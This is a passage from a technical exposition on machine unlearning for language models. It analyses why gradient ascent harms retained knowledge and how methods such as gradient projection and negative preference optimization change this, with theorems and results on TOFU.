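Suppose the retain set contains another author of historical fiction. The product of the two context vectors is 1, and the model gives "historical" a probability of 0.90 there too, with the other three words as in the early state of the four-word example. A first ascent step on Carmen Montenegro's genre, with $\eta = 1$, raises the loss on the other author by about 0.015. If the prediction for the other author is still intact when the probability of "historical" for Montenegro has fallen to 0.01, a step at that point raises the loss by 0.145, about ten times as much, because the gradient has grown. If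 the other author writes crime fiction instead, the step can lower the loss on that author, because reducing the probability of "historical" in a similar context raises that of "crime". In this layer, the damage falls mainly on examples that share both the kind of context and the answer.

### Measuring the side effect with the G-effect

The gradient effect, or G-effect, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, turns this product into a measuring tool. For a forget loss $\ell_f$ and a measure of risk $\mathcal{R}$, which in their experiments is the ordinary prediction loss, its value at training step $t$ is

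$$e^{(t)} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}; \theta^{(t)})^\top\, \nabla_\theta \ell_f(\mathcal{D}_f; \theta^{(t)})$$

The G-effect $e^{(t)}$ is called the unlearning G-effect when $\mathcal{D}$ is the forget set and the retaining G-effect when $\mathcal{D}$ is the rest of the training data. A descent step of size $\eta$ on the forget loss changes the risk on $\mathcal{D}$ by about $-\eta e^{(t)}$, so a good forget loss has a strongly negative unlearning G-effect and a retaining G-effect of zero or more.

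The forget loss in gradient ascent is the prediction loss with its sign reversed, so the two quantities become

$$e_u = -\lVert \nabla \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}_f) \rVert^2, \qquad e_r = -\nabla \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}_r)^\top \nabla \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}_f)$$

A small enough gradient-ascent step always makes the model forget some of the forget set. It doesn't harm performance on the retained data only if the gradients of the two sets are at right angles or point in opposing directions. Wang and colleagues argue that an update that forgets one set without harming the other should exist as long as the two gradients differ, but the ascent loss has no term that favors such an update.

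Computing the G-effect requires a gradient over each dataset at every step measured, which takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters. Wang and colleagues therefore focused on TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, training for five epochs, or about 60 steps. Because the G-effect is a dot product, and so a sum over parameters, they could also split it by layer to measure each layer's contribution.

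Under gradient ascent, the unlearning G-effect dropped from about zero to $-3.5 \times 10^5$. The retaining G-effect fell on a similar scale, so the model was losing other knowledge about as fast as the knowledge it was meant to lose. Most of this happened between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, the gain in forgetting could exceed the damage. Late in training, both values returned towards zero. Because the G-effect is a rate of change, this means that little further damage was occurring, not that the model had recovered.

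They attribute the excess to what they call inverse confidence. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, the gradient contains the factor $1/p$, which exceeded $10^{17}$ at around step 30. That figure exaggerates the effect, because $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$, and the gradient on the token's own logit still has size $1-p$. For a memorised token with a probability of 0.99, this grows from 0.01 to almost 1. The unlearning G-effect squares the gradient, so growth in the errors can multiply it by up to 10,000. Anything beyond that has to come from logits that have become more sensitive to the parameters, or from the gradients of different examples lining up. (The weighted losses that the same analysis led to reduce the step on forgotten tokens, which makes sense under either explanation.)

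When split by layer, the values were much larger in the first eleven layers than in the middle or deep ones. The input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, contributed almost nothing. The output layer's value was also large and, unlike the others, did not return to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer keeps rescaling the logits to lower a loss that has no minimum. They also conclude that ascent distorts general knowledge in the early layers, but they rely on previous research for the idea that such knowledge is held there. Their own measurements show where the damage occurred but don't identify the kind of knowledge affected.

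A retain loss reduces the damage but does not always prevent it. In tests with NPO as the forget loss, both cross-entropy and KL divergence from the reference model counteracted the damage, and the KL term had the stronger effect. But gradient ascent with the KL term still ended with a model utility of zero on TOFU's 5% and 10% tasks, for both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B.

The method's creators acknowledge that their derivation treats the loss as nearly linear and drops a matrix that describes its curvature, and that a model's likelihood can be a misleading guide to what it knows. A negative retaining G-effect is therefore good evidence that a step raises the loss on other data, but weaker evidence about which abilities the model loses.

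### When the forget set resembles the rest of the data

The gradient product will usually be large when the forget and retain sets have much in common. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that this dependence is a central reason for the failure of ascent, with or without descent on the retain set. They begin with a forget set $\mathcal{F}$ picked at random from the training data. The retrained model has never seen these examples, so for that model they are simply more test data. Its accuracy on them should match its accuracy on the test distribution, up to chance:

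$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{test}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{F}}| \geq \epsilon\big) \leq 2\, e^{-2|\mathcal{F}|\epsilon^2}$$

With 400 forget examples, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points or more between the retrained model's forget-set and test accuracy is below 0.1%. With 40 examples, the upper bound on that chance is 90%, which is too loose to be useful. If the retrained model scores 90% on test data, an unlearned model that scores 50% on a large random forget set has missed its target.

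They go further and claim that lowering the score on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance. The inequality does not establish this, because it concerns only the retrained model. A sufficiently flexible network could in principle learn wrong answers to only those 400 examples and answer everything else as before. It would differ from the retrained model, but its test accuracy would not change. Test performance has to fall only if the network cannot distinguish the forget examples from similar ones, which depends on the gradients.

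The argument is also weaker when someone chooses the forget set for its content. The goal on WMDP is low accuracy on hazardous questions, whatever a retrained model would score. TOFU fits the argument better because its fictional authors are interchangeable, but it has 20 questions about each one. Those questions are not independent draws, so the bound would be looser than their number suggests.

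### Logistic regression: moving away from the retrained model

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues studied where descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set lead in logistic regression, a linear classifier, using the exponential loss as a simpler substitute for the usual loss. The data fall into blocks that share no features, and every example in a block pushes the same weight $w_j$ in the same direction. The loss also includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights.

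Let block $j$ contain $|\mathcal{R}_j|$ retained examples and $\alpha|\mathcal{R}_j|$ forgotten ones, and let $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ be the full, retain and forget sets. The weight has a closed form in all three cases:

$$w_j^{\mathrm{original}} = W\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)|\mathcal{R}_j|}{\lambda|\mathcal{D}|}\right), \quad w_j^{\mathrm{retrained}} = W\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{R}_j|}{\lambda|\mathcal{R}|}\right), \quad w_j^{\mathrm{DA}} = W\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{R}_j|}{\lambda|\mathcal{R}|} - \frac{\alpha|\mathcal{R}_j|}{\lambda|\mathcal{F}|}\right)$$

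DA stands for descent-ascent, and $W$ is the Lambert function, which solves $W(z)e^{W(z)} = z$ and increases with $z$ over the relevant range. The table gives the results of these formulas for a dataset of 1,000 examples, 200 of which are to be forgotten, with $\lambda = 0.01$. Each of the three blocks has 100 retained examples.

| Forgotten examples in the block | Original weight | Retrained weight | Where descent-ascent leads |
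|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.57 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 1.89 | falls without limit |

The block with 10 forgotten examples loses proportionally fewer examples than the rest of the data, so it makes up a larger part of what remains and its retrained weight is higher than the original. Ascent on any example in the block lowers the weight, moving it away from the retrained value from the first step, so early stopping cannot help. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this happens for a range of $\alpha$, which for this dataset is about 0.04 to 0.25.

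With 25 forgotten examples, the block loses examples in exact proportion to its size, as it would on average under random selection. The original weight already equals the retrained one, so nothing needs to change. Descent-ascent still sets the weight to zero, because the average pull of the retained examples cancels the average push of the forgotten ones. With a smaller penalty $\lambda$, the correct weight would be larger, and so would the error.

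The last block behaves more as the designers of ascent would expect. It loses more than its share, so retraining would lower its weight from 2.01 to 1.89. Descent-ascent also lowers the weight, but continues past 1.89. Stopping it at the right time would work here, and the early gains that Wang and colleagues measured on TOFU may have a similar cause.

Alternating small ascent and descent steps instead of combining them gives almost the same result. A second-order term keeps the weight from diverging but does not correct its direction. The examples need not be identical. When the retained examples have features $(1, \epsilon)$ and the forgotten ones $(\epsilon, 1)$, numerical calculations show a range of forget-set sizes for which descent-ascent ends up further from the retrained model than the original model was.

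### A mistake that later training cannot repair

Many unlearning methods follow ascent with further training on the retain set, in the hope of repairing the damage. A small example shows how this can fail. The classifier receives $x$ and $x^2$ as inputs, has two adjustable parameters, and sees 14 points at four positions:

| Position $x$ | Label | Number of points |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 |
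| 1 | positive | 4 |
| 3 | negative | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 4 |

The label changes three times from left to right, but a quadratic function can change sign only twice. The classifier therefore has to get some position wrong, and it makes the fewest errors by mislabeling the single point at 3, which leaves 13 of the 14 points correct.

Now suppose that someone asks to forget two of the four points at position 4. A retrained model still has two positive points there, so it keeps the same boundary and labels 11 of the 12 remaining points correctly. Under descent-ascent, the two points being forgotten cancel the two retained points at the same position, so the loss behaves as if position 4 were empty. Training then produces a boundary that classifies position 3 correctly but misclassifies the two retained points at position 4. The new boundary is a local minimum, a solution that no small change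 improves, so further training on the retain set does not restore the old one.

Smaller ascent steps would avoid the cancellation in this case, but according to Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, a similar counterexample exists for any ratio between the two step sizes. For instance, if the forget steps are twice as large as the retain steps, the same cancellation occurs when position 4 starts with three points instead of four and only one is to be forgotten.

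### The neural-network experiments

The same researchers tested ascent on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. They used nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Three were random, and the other six contained images with an especially strong and similar influence on the model's predictions. They tried 35 settings for ascent alone and 48 for ascent followed by descent on the retain set. For each combination of forget set and settings, they trained 100 unlearned models and compared their predictions with those of 100 retrained models.

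Most runs either left the model close to the original or broke it. With ten random images, some ascent runs appeared to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which a developer could not have identified without retrained models. The researchers call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion", since a large enough search will turn up a good run by luck. On a set of highly influential images, no setting showed any sign of unlearning. On another influential set, some runs with added descent worked, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much compute as retraining.

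These results agree with the theory but do not isolate the cause it proposes. Influential images differ from random ones both in how strongly they affect the model and in how they relate to the retain set, and the researchers describe their explanation of why these images are harder to unlearn as an intuition. They propose a more direct test that would measure the influence between the forget and retain sets and check whether unlearning gets worse as it increases. The experiments also used classifiers with ten possible outputs, and language models may behave differently.

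A side experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows how a poor method can look good. Many of the images are nearly identical, so retraining without some of them produces almost the same model, and a method that does almost nothing will score well. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how far the original and retrained models differ before testing any method.

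### A proof that one step can succeed

There is also a theorem in favour of ascent. In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) prove that a single ascent step of the right size can unlearn a training example. They rely on an earlier result about linear classifiers and simple networks trained for a long time by gradient descent. Such training approaches a solution of the maximum-margin problem, which asks for the smallest weights that still classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. At such a solution, the parameters are a weighted sum with one term per example:

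$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta N(x_i; \theta), \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

Here $N$ is the model's output, $y_i$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much example $i$ contributes.

The gradient of the loss on example $l$ points along the $l$-th term of this sum, so an ascent step with the right learning rate subtracts that term, $\lambda_l y_l \nabla_\theta N(x_l; \theta)$, and leaves the other terms in place. In a linear classifier, the output for another example $x_t$ changes by $\lambda_l |x_l^\top x_t|$, so the step does little harm if the two examples share almost no features.

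In a two-layer network, the step can also switch some neurons on or off for the retained examples, which would change those examples' gradients. To handle this, the proof constructs slightly corrected weights that keep every neuron in its previous state, then shows that the plain ascent step ends very close to them. The theorem extends to several examples at once, with a separately chosen coefficient for each. For data from two opposite clusters, the unlearned network also classifies new points about as well as the original.

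Melamed and colleagues' criterion for success requires the unlearned parameters to point in nearly the same direction as some approximate solution for the retained data. They describe this as a necessary condition for successful unlearning. For a linear classifier, the step comes close to the retrained model because there is only one exact solution. But a network can have many, so the criterion can be met even if retraining would have led to a different one.

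The quality of the approximation also depends on the step size. In an experiment with ten training points in 1,000 dimensions, steps much smaller or larger than the prescribed one gave a worse approximation. The prescribed size depends on $\lambda_l$, which nobody can directly determine for a large language model.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two theorems make nearly opposite assumptions about the data. Melamed and colleagues require every pair of examples to be almost at right angles. With ten training points and 100 neurons, their condition limits the inner product of any two inputs to 0.0000025. Two random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03. In the logistic-regression case, examples in the same block overlap completely.

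Applying the single-step recipe to such a block shows that the results are compatible. Suppose four identical examples share one weight. The maximum-margin problem sets this weight to 1, and each example may contribute 0.25. An ascent step that removes one contribution lowers the weight to 0.75, but retraining on the other three examples would keep it at 1. Ascent therefore moves the model away from the retrained one, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues predict. Their analysis also follows descent-ascent to its end point, while the positive theorem covers one carefully measured step.

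Language data probably contain both text that shares little with the rest of the training set and text that shares a lot. The title of an invented novel may be an example of the first, while the grammar of the sentence around it appears everywhere. Gradient ascent on the whole answer lowers the probability of both the title and the grammatical patterns around it.

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, study the range between the extremes with a quantity they call coherence, which measures how far different examples curve the loss in the same directions. In a simplified version with a single direction, let $\delta$ be the distance from the original solution, $h_r$ and $h_f$ the curvature due to the retain and forget sets, and $\rho$ the weight on forgetting. Each step gives

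$$\delta \leftarrow \big[\,1 - \eta(1-\rho)h_r + \eta\rho h_f\,\big]\,\delta$$

If the two curvatures are equal and $\rho = 0.3$, the bracket is $1 - 0.4\eta h$, so with a small learning rate the model returns to its starting point. If only the forget set's loss has curvature in this direction, the bracket exceeds 1 and the model moves away. High coherence between the sets therefore makes it harder for unlearning to move the model away from the original solution.

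Chang and Khanna also use a model of a small two-layer image network to show that stronger memorisation can make forgetting easier. An example memorised through its peculiarities shares less with other examples than one learned through a common pattern. This fits the contrast between a book title and an author's genre. However, they count leaving the original solution as successful unlearning, so a model that collapses also counts as a success. Their condition predicts when the model will move, but a developer still has to check whether it moved towards the retrained model.

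### Damage that the usual scores miss

If harm follows shared features, it should be worst on material close to the forget set, and a test on distant material will understate it. TOFU results from Wang and colleagues show how much a single score can miss. On the 1% task, they trained Llama-2-7B with NPO and a KL retain loss, and kept 400 retained questions out of the unlearning procedure for evaluation. Model utility fell only from 0.635 to 0.624, but extraction strength, which is high when a model needs little help to reproduce an answer, fell from 0.83 to 0.48 on retained data and from 0.53 to 0.39 on rephrased versions. Part of this drop in extraction strength may be lost wording rather than lost facts.

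*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko et al., 2025) uses the term "knowledge holes" for harmless knowledge that is lost during unlearning but whose loss standard benchmarks don't detect. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, addresses a related weakness by testing cases where the forget and retain material overlap. Such tests are needed for WMDP because, when general Wikipedia text is the retain set, the retain loss gives little direct protection to ordinary biology, the subject most likely to share features with the hazardous material.

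### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

If the harm comes from one component of the update, an obvious remedy is to take that component out. *GRU* (2025), short for gradient rectified unlearning, adopts this approach. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ that of the retain loss. A descent step along $g_f$ raises the retain loss when $g_f^\top g_r$ is negative. In that case, one can subtract the part of $g_f$ that lies along $g_r$:

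$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

The new direction is at right angles to $g_r$, so to first order the retain loss stays the same. However, the model forgets more slowly. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two original gradients, the corrected step achieves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the original reduction in the forget loss. This is 91% for a cosine of −0.3 but only 19% for −0.9.

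That loss of speed may be an advantage when the forget set is random. In a logistic regression with a single block, the retain and forget gradients lie along the same line, so projection removes the whole ascent step. The weight stays at its original value, which is also the value retraining would give, whereas plain descent-ascent would drive it to zero. When the forget set has features of its own, projection leaves a direction in which the model can still forget.

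Projection protects retained abilities only as well as $g_r$ represents them. Developers usually estimate this gradient from a small batch of retain examples, and it describes their average loss, so the corrected step can still harm one example while helping another. Projection therefore cannot protect the harmless biology in the WMDP case unless the retain set contains something similar. Curvature can also raise the retain loss when the steps are large or numerous. Projection also doesn't give the ascent loss a minimum, so training can keep lowering the probability of answers the model has already forgotten, along any direction that does not conflict with the retain gradient.

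## Negative preference optimization

Retain losses and gradient projection do not change the ascent loss, which has no minimum and pushes hardest on answers the model has already forgotten. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss in negative preference optimization (NPO), which pushes each forget-set answer in the same direction as gradient ascent. The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The idea comes from preference training, where a similar weakening had already proved important.

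### From pairs of answers to rejected answers alone

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns from their choices. The usual description of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a reward $R(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

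Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%.

The older procedure trains a separate network to estimate the rewards. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high rewards, while a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ holds it near the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both stages. The model that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form:

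$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so it is very expensive even to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The model's own log-ratio to the reference model can therefore stand in for the reward, and ordinary gradient descent can fit it to people's choices. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

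$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The gradient of direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the log-likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It also weights each pair, with a large weight while the model ranks the two answers incorrectly and a smaller one as it learns the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. Half of that unweighted update is gradient ascent on the rejected answer's loss, so the result resembles the collapse that gradient ascent causes in unlearning.

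A forget set supplies only rejected answers. TOFU lists what the model should stop saying about Carmen Montenegro, but it doesn't list anything better to say. Zhang and colleagues therefore deleted the preferred answer from the formula and doubled the factor in front. Because $-\log \sigma(-t) = \log(1 + e^{t})$, the resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

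Deleting the preferred answer has the same effect as setting its log-ratio to zero, as if each forget-set answer were compared with an imaginary answer whose probability never changes. The theory behind DPO doesn't cover this step, which Wang and colleagues describe as heuristic, because $Z(x)$ cancelled only when there were two real answers to compare. The argument for NPO therefore has to come from how the loss behaves.

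### The loss and its gradient weight

Each example contributes $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r)$ to the NPO loss, where $r = (\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))^\beta$. Before unlearning, $r$ is 1, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 13.9. As the answer's probability approaches zero, so do $r$ and the loss. The NPO loss can never become negative, whereas the ascent loss has no lower bound. No finite change to the parameters brings the NPO loss to exactly zero, so training can always lower it a little further.

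The derivative of $r$ is $\beta r \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the gradient of the loss follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\,w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big], \qquad w = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, with each example weighted by $w$, so Ren and colleagues list NPO among the variants of gradient ascent. The weight starts at 1 because of the doubled factor, which makes the first step plain gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues consider this a weakness of the method. The weight approaches zero as the model forgets the answer. If updates on other examples make the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, the weight rises above 1, up to a limit of 2.

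The table shows how the weight depends on the fall in the answer's log-likelihood since unlearning began. The loss is for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Fall in log-likelihood | Loss | Weight, β = 0.01 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.00009 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.013 | less than 0.000000001 |

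An answer's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, so a fall of 10 can be a moderate change for each token. In a 20-token answer, each token keeps on average about 61% of its former probability after a fall of 10, and about 8% after a fall of 50.

NPO applies one weight to all tokens of an answer. In the four-word example, the probability of "historical" fell from 0.90 to 0.01, which lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5. If the other tokens of the answer are as likely as before, the weight at $\beta = 0.1$ is still 0.78, so NPO lowers the logit of "historical" by 0.77, compared with 0.99 for ascent. If all 20 tokens of an answer had fallen that far, the weight would be about 0.0002. Because the weight depends on the likelihood of the whole answer, NPO can keep lowering the logit of a token that is already improbable.

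The weight also changes which examples dominate a batch. Answers that the model no longer gives dominate under gradient ascent, but NPO soon reduces their contribution to almost nothing, so its updates come mainly from answers that the model still gives.

NPO also changes the balance between the forget and retain losses. Under gradient ascent, a forgotten token's logit gradient is about 20 times that of a retained token with a probability of 0.95. Under NPO, the forgotten token's gradient is only 0.013 once the answer's log-likelihood has fallen by 50, compared with 0.05 for the retained token. Unlike the GradDiff loss, the combined loss of NPO and cross-entropy has a lower bound, because neither term can be negative.

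### What β controls

When $\beta$ is very small, NPO is gradient ascent. Let $\ell = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so that $r = e^{\beta \ell}$. For small $\beta$,

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta \ell}\big) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \ell + \frac{\beta \ell^2}{4} + \dots$$

The leading term grows as $\beta$ shrinks, but it doesn't depend on the parameters, so it doesn't affect training. This leaves $\ell$ in the limit, the ascent loss minus the reference model's fixed log-likelihood. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient also approaches the ascent gradient, as $r$ and the weight both tend to 1. The next term of the series, $\beta \ell^2/4$, is the first to restrain the ascent. It is proportional to $\beta$ and to the square of the distance from the reference model.

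At the other extreme, a very large $\beta$ turns the loss for each example into twice the larger of $\ell$ and zero. NPO then stops pushing an answer down as soon as it is less likely than it was under the reference model. So $\beta$ determines how far an answer's log-probability must fall before NPO mostly stops lowering it. The table shows how to convert between settings. The weight depends only on $\beta$ times the fall, so $\beta = 0.5$ gives the same weight as $\beta = 0.1$ after a fifth of the fall.

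There is no theory for choosing β, because the right drop in probability differs between answers and could only be measured with the retrained model. A value of 0.1 is common in DPO, and Zhang and colleagues used it for the DPO runs in their TOFU experiments. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, searches over 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

Wang and colleagues used the G-effect to study how $\beta$ changes NPO on TOFU's 5% task. Larger values made both the unlearning and the retaining G-effect smaller and brought them back towards zero sooner. Both were much smaller than under gradient ascent, so NPO forgot less per step and did less damage. With $\beta$ at 1 or 2, they judged the damage to other data to be smaller than the gain in forgetting. The average NPO weight fell quickly from 1 to 0 during training.

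### How fast the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues compare the two losses in a theorem about logistic regression. Imagine unlearning one example. Let $b$ be the amount by which the log-odds of its label have fallen since the start. Under ascent, each further step lowers them by a roughly constant amount once the label has become unlikely, and $b$ grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$. Under NPO the same step has a weight of between $r$ and $2r$, and $r$ is roughly $e^{-\beta b}$. With $c$ for the remaining constants and $\eta$ for the learning rate,

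$$\frac{db}{dt} \approx c\,\eta\, e^{-\beta b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b(t) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + \beta c\,\eta\, t)$$

If $c\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, gradient ascent lowers the log-odds by about 100 in 100 steps, and NPO lowers them by about 24. After 1,000 steps the reductions are about 1,000 and 46, and after 10,000 steps they are about 10,000 and 69. Each tenfold increase in steps adds about 23 to the reduction under NPO.

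The theorem extends this to $n$ forget examples, with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. It measures the drift $D_t$ as the square root of the summed squared changes in their logits. Up to constant factors, which may differ between the upper and lower bounds,

$$D_t^{\mathrm{GA}} \sim \frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad D_t^{\mathrm{NPO}} \sim \sqrt{n}\, \log\left(1 + C\,\frac{\eta\, t}{n}\right)$$

The drift is linear in the number of steps for gradient ascent and logarithmic for NPO. Zhang and colleagues describe this as exponentially slower.

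The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model is a logistic regression with two labels, and plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate trains it.
- There are no more forget examples than input dimensions, and no input is a combination of the others.
- The inputs are nearly at right angles. The product of any two may not exceed a constant divided by $n$, so the condition becomes stricter as the forget set grows.
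- The starting weights and the lengths of the inputs stay within fixed limits.
- The loss has no retain term.

When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, a step on one forget example hardly affects the others, so each follows almost the same path as the single example above. Language data don't meet this condition when answers share a template, as they do in TOFU.

*IMU* (2025), which proposes another weighted form of ascent, gives a later result for logistic regression that doesn't list the condition on the angles. But it gives only upper bounds on drift. Its bound on NPO's squared drift is the bound for ascent multiplied by the squared norm of NPO's weights. This doesn't prove that NPO drifts less, because an upper bound doesn't rule out that ascent barely moves. Zhang and colleagues' theorem separates the two methods because it bounds the drift of each from above and below.

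Even where the theorem's assumptions hold, the logits drift without limit under NPO. The drift grows only logarithmically, but a long enough run still takes the logits as far from their starting point as a shorter run of gradient ascent. The theorem also covers only the logits of the forget examples and includes no retain set or measure of utility. Whether a given drift harms other knowledge depends on how much the forget and retain data overlap.

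NPO drifts more slowly than gradient ascent, but it can still move in the wrong direction. In the logistic-regression blocks that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues studied, retraining sometimes raises a parameter that ascent lowers. NPO's update on a block of identical examples is ascent's update times a positive number, so it lowers the parameter too. Adding a retain loss can help NPO in a way that it can't help ascent, because the retained examples can pull the model back as the weight $w$ shrinks.

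### Whether NPO does more than slow ascent down

For a single example, NPO follows the same path through parameter space as gradient ascent, but more slowly, so a developer could get the same model by stopping ascent early. NPO can do better only when there are several examples or a retain loss, because the weights it gives to the examples' gradients then change the direction of the combined step.

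Wang and colleagues looked for a benefit of NPO's weighting beyond early stopping. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of an NPO run, they compared each forget example's weight with how much an ascent step on that example alone would harm performance on the retained data. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples that did little harm, which steers the update towards safer examples. However, these examples also contributed less to forgetting.

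The match was far from perfect. Some examples that would have helped forgetting a lot while doing almost no harm received small weights, and some with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 did considerable harm. The formula for $w$ does not use the retain set, so any protection it gives is a by-product. It arises because the answers the model has forgotten least tend to be the ones whose gradients do the least damage at that moment.

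The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the TOFU experiments use AdamW, which divides its steps by a running average of the gradients' recent size. With the usual settings, this average covers about a thousand steps, while ten epochs on TOFU's 10% task take only about 125. The large early gradients therefore still affect the average at the end of training, and the steps shrink as NPO's weights fade. In a run of many thousands of steps, the average would gradually fall to match the smaller gradients, and the steps would regain part of their size.

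### The synthetic experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tested NPO in the small classification experiment where gradient ascent matched the retrained model on the forget points but drifted away from it on the retain points. They generated the points in 16 dimensions and passed them through a fixed random layer, so unlearning adjusted only the weights on top. Before unlearning, the KL divergence from the retrained model was 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set. Each method then had 2,000 steps to lower the divergence on the forget set without raising it on the retain set.

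Besides ascent and NPO, each with and without a retain loss, the experiment included two methods that use a replacement label, both with a retain loss. One trained the model on coin-flip labels for the forget points, and the other was DPO with a coin flip as the preferred label. A grid search set the learning rates and $\beta$. NPO had a learning rate of 0.005, ten times that of ascent, because ascent needed a small learning rate to remain stable.

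Every method except the coin-flip training came within 0.005 of the retrained model on the forget set in fewer than 1,200 steps. On the retain set, the distances for NPO and DPO, each with a retain loss, rose slowly and then levelled off. Both use the fading weight, but only DPO uses a preferred label, which suggests that the weight prevents the collapse.

Comparing methods after equal numbers of steps would favour those that change the model less, so Zhang and colleagues also plotted the distance on the retain set against the distance on the forget set along each run. NPO with a retain loss had the best trade-off, with the smallest distance on the retain set for a given distance on the forget set. Among the methods that don't use the retain set, NPO did better than gradient ascent. Reducing $\beta$ moved NPO's curve towards that of gradient ascent, as expected from the small-$\beta$ limit.

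A second version of the experiment drew both groups of points from the same distribution, so that only the labels distinguished them. The distances on the two sets are then equal, so there is no trade-off between them. NPO with a retain loss again came closest to the retrained model, this time with $\beta = 10$ instead of 1. This tenfold change between two versions of a toy problem suggests that the best $\beta$ for one task is a poor guide to the best value for another.

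### Results on TOFU

The main test used Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, with the same ten epochs, learning rate and five random seeds as the ascent runs that collapsed. Zhang and colleagues tried NPO alone, with cross-entropy on the retain set and with a KL retain loss. They compared these three variants with nine other methods:

- gradient ascent, alone and with either retain loss
- training on "I don't know" answers, with a retain loss
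- DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, alone and with either retain loss
- Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers instead of pairs, alone and with a retain loss

KTO's loss is nearly the same as NPO's, except that it shifts the log-ratio by an estimate of the model's average divergence from the reference model. KTO therefore measures the change in an answer's likelihood relative to how far the model has moved in general.

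On the 1% task, all three NPO variants reached almost perfect forget quality, and some other methods also passed the 0.05 threshold. This task is the easiest to pass because it has only 40 questions, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss a gap of up to about 0.30 between the two distributions. On the 5% task, only the NPO variants passed. On the 10% task, none of the nine other methods passed, and NPO with the cross-entropy retain loss was the only variant that passed while largely keeping its utility.

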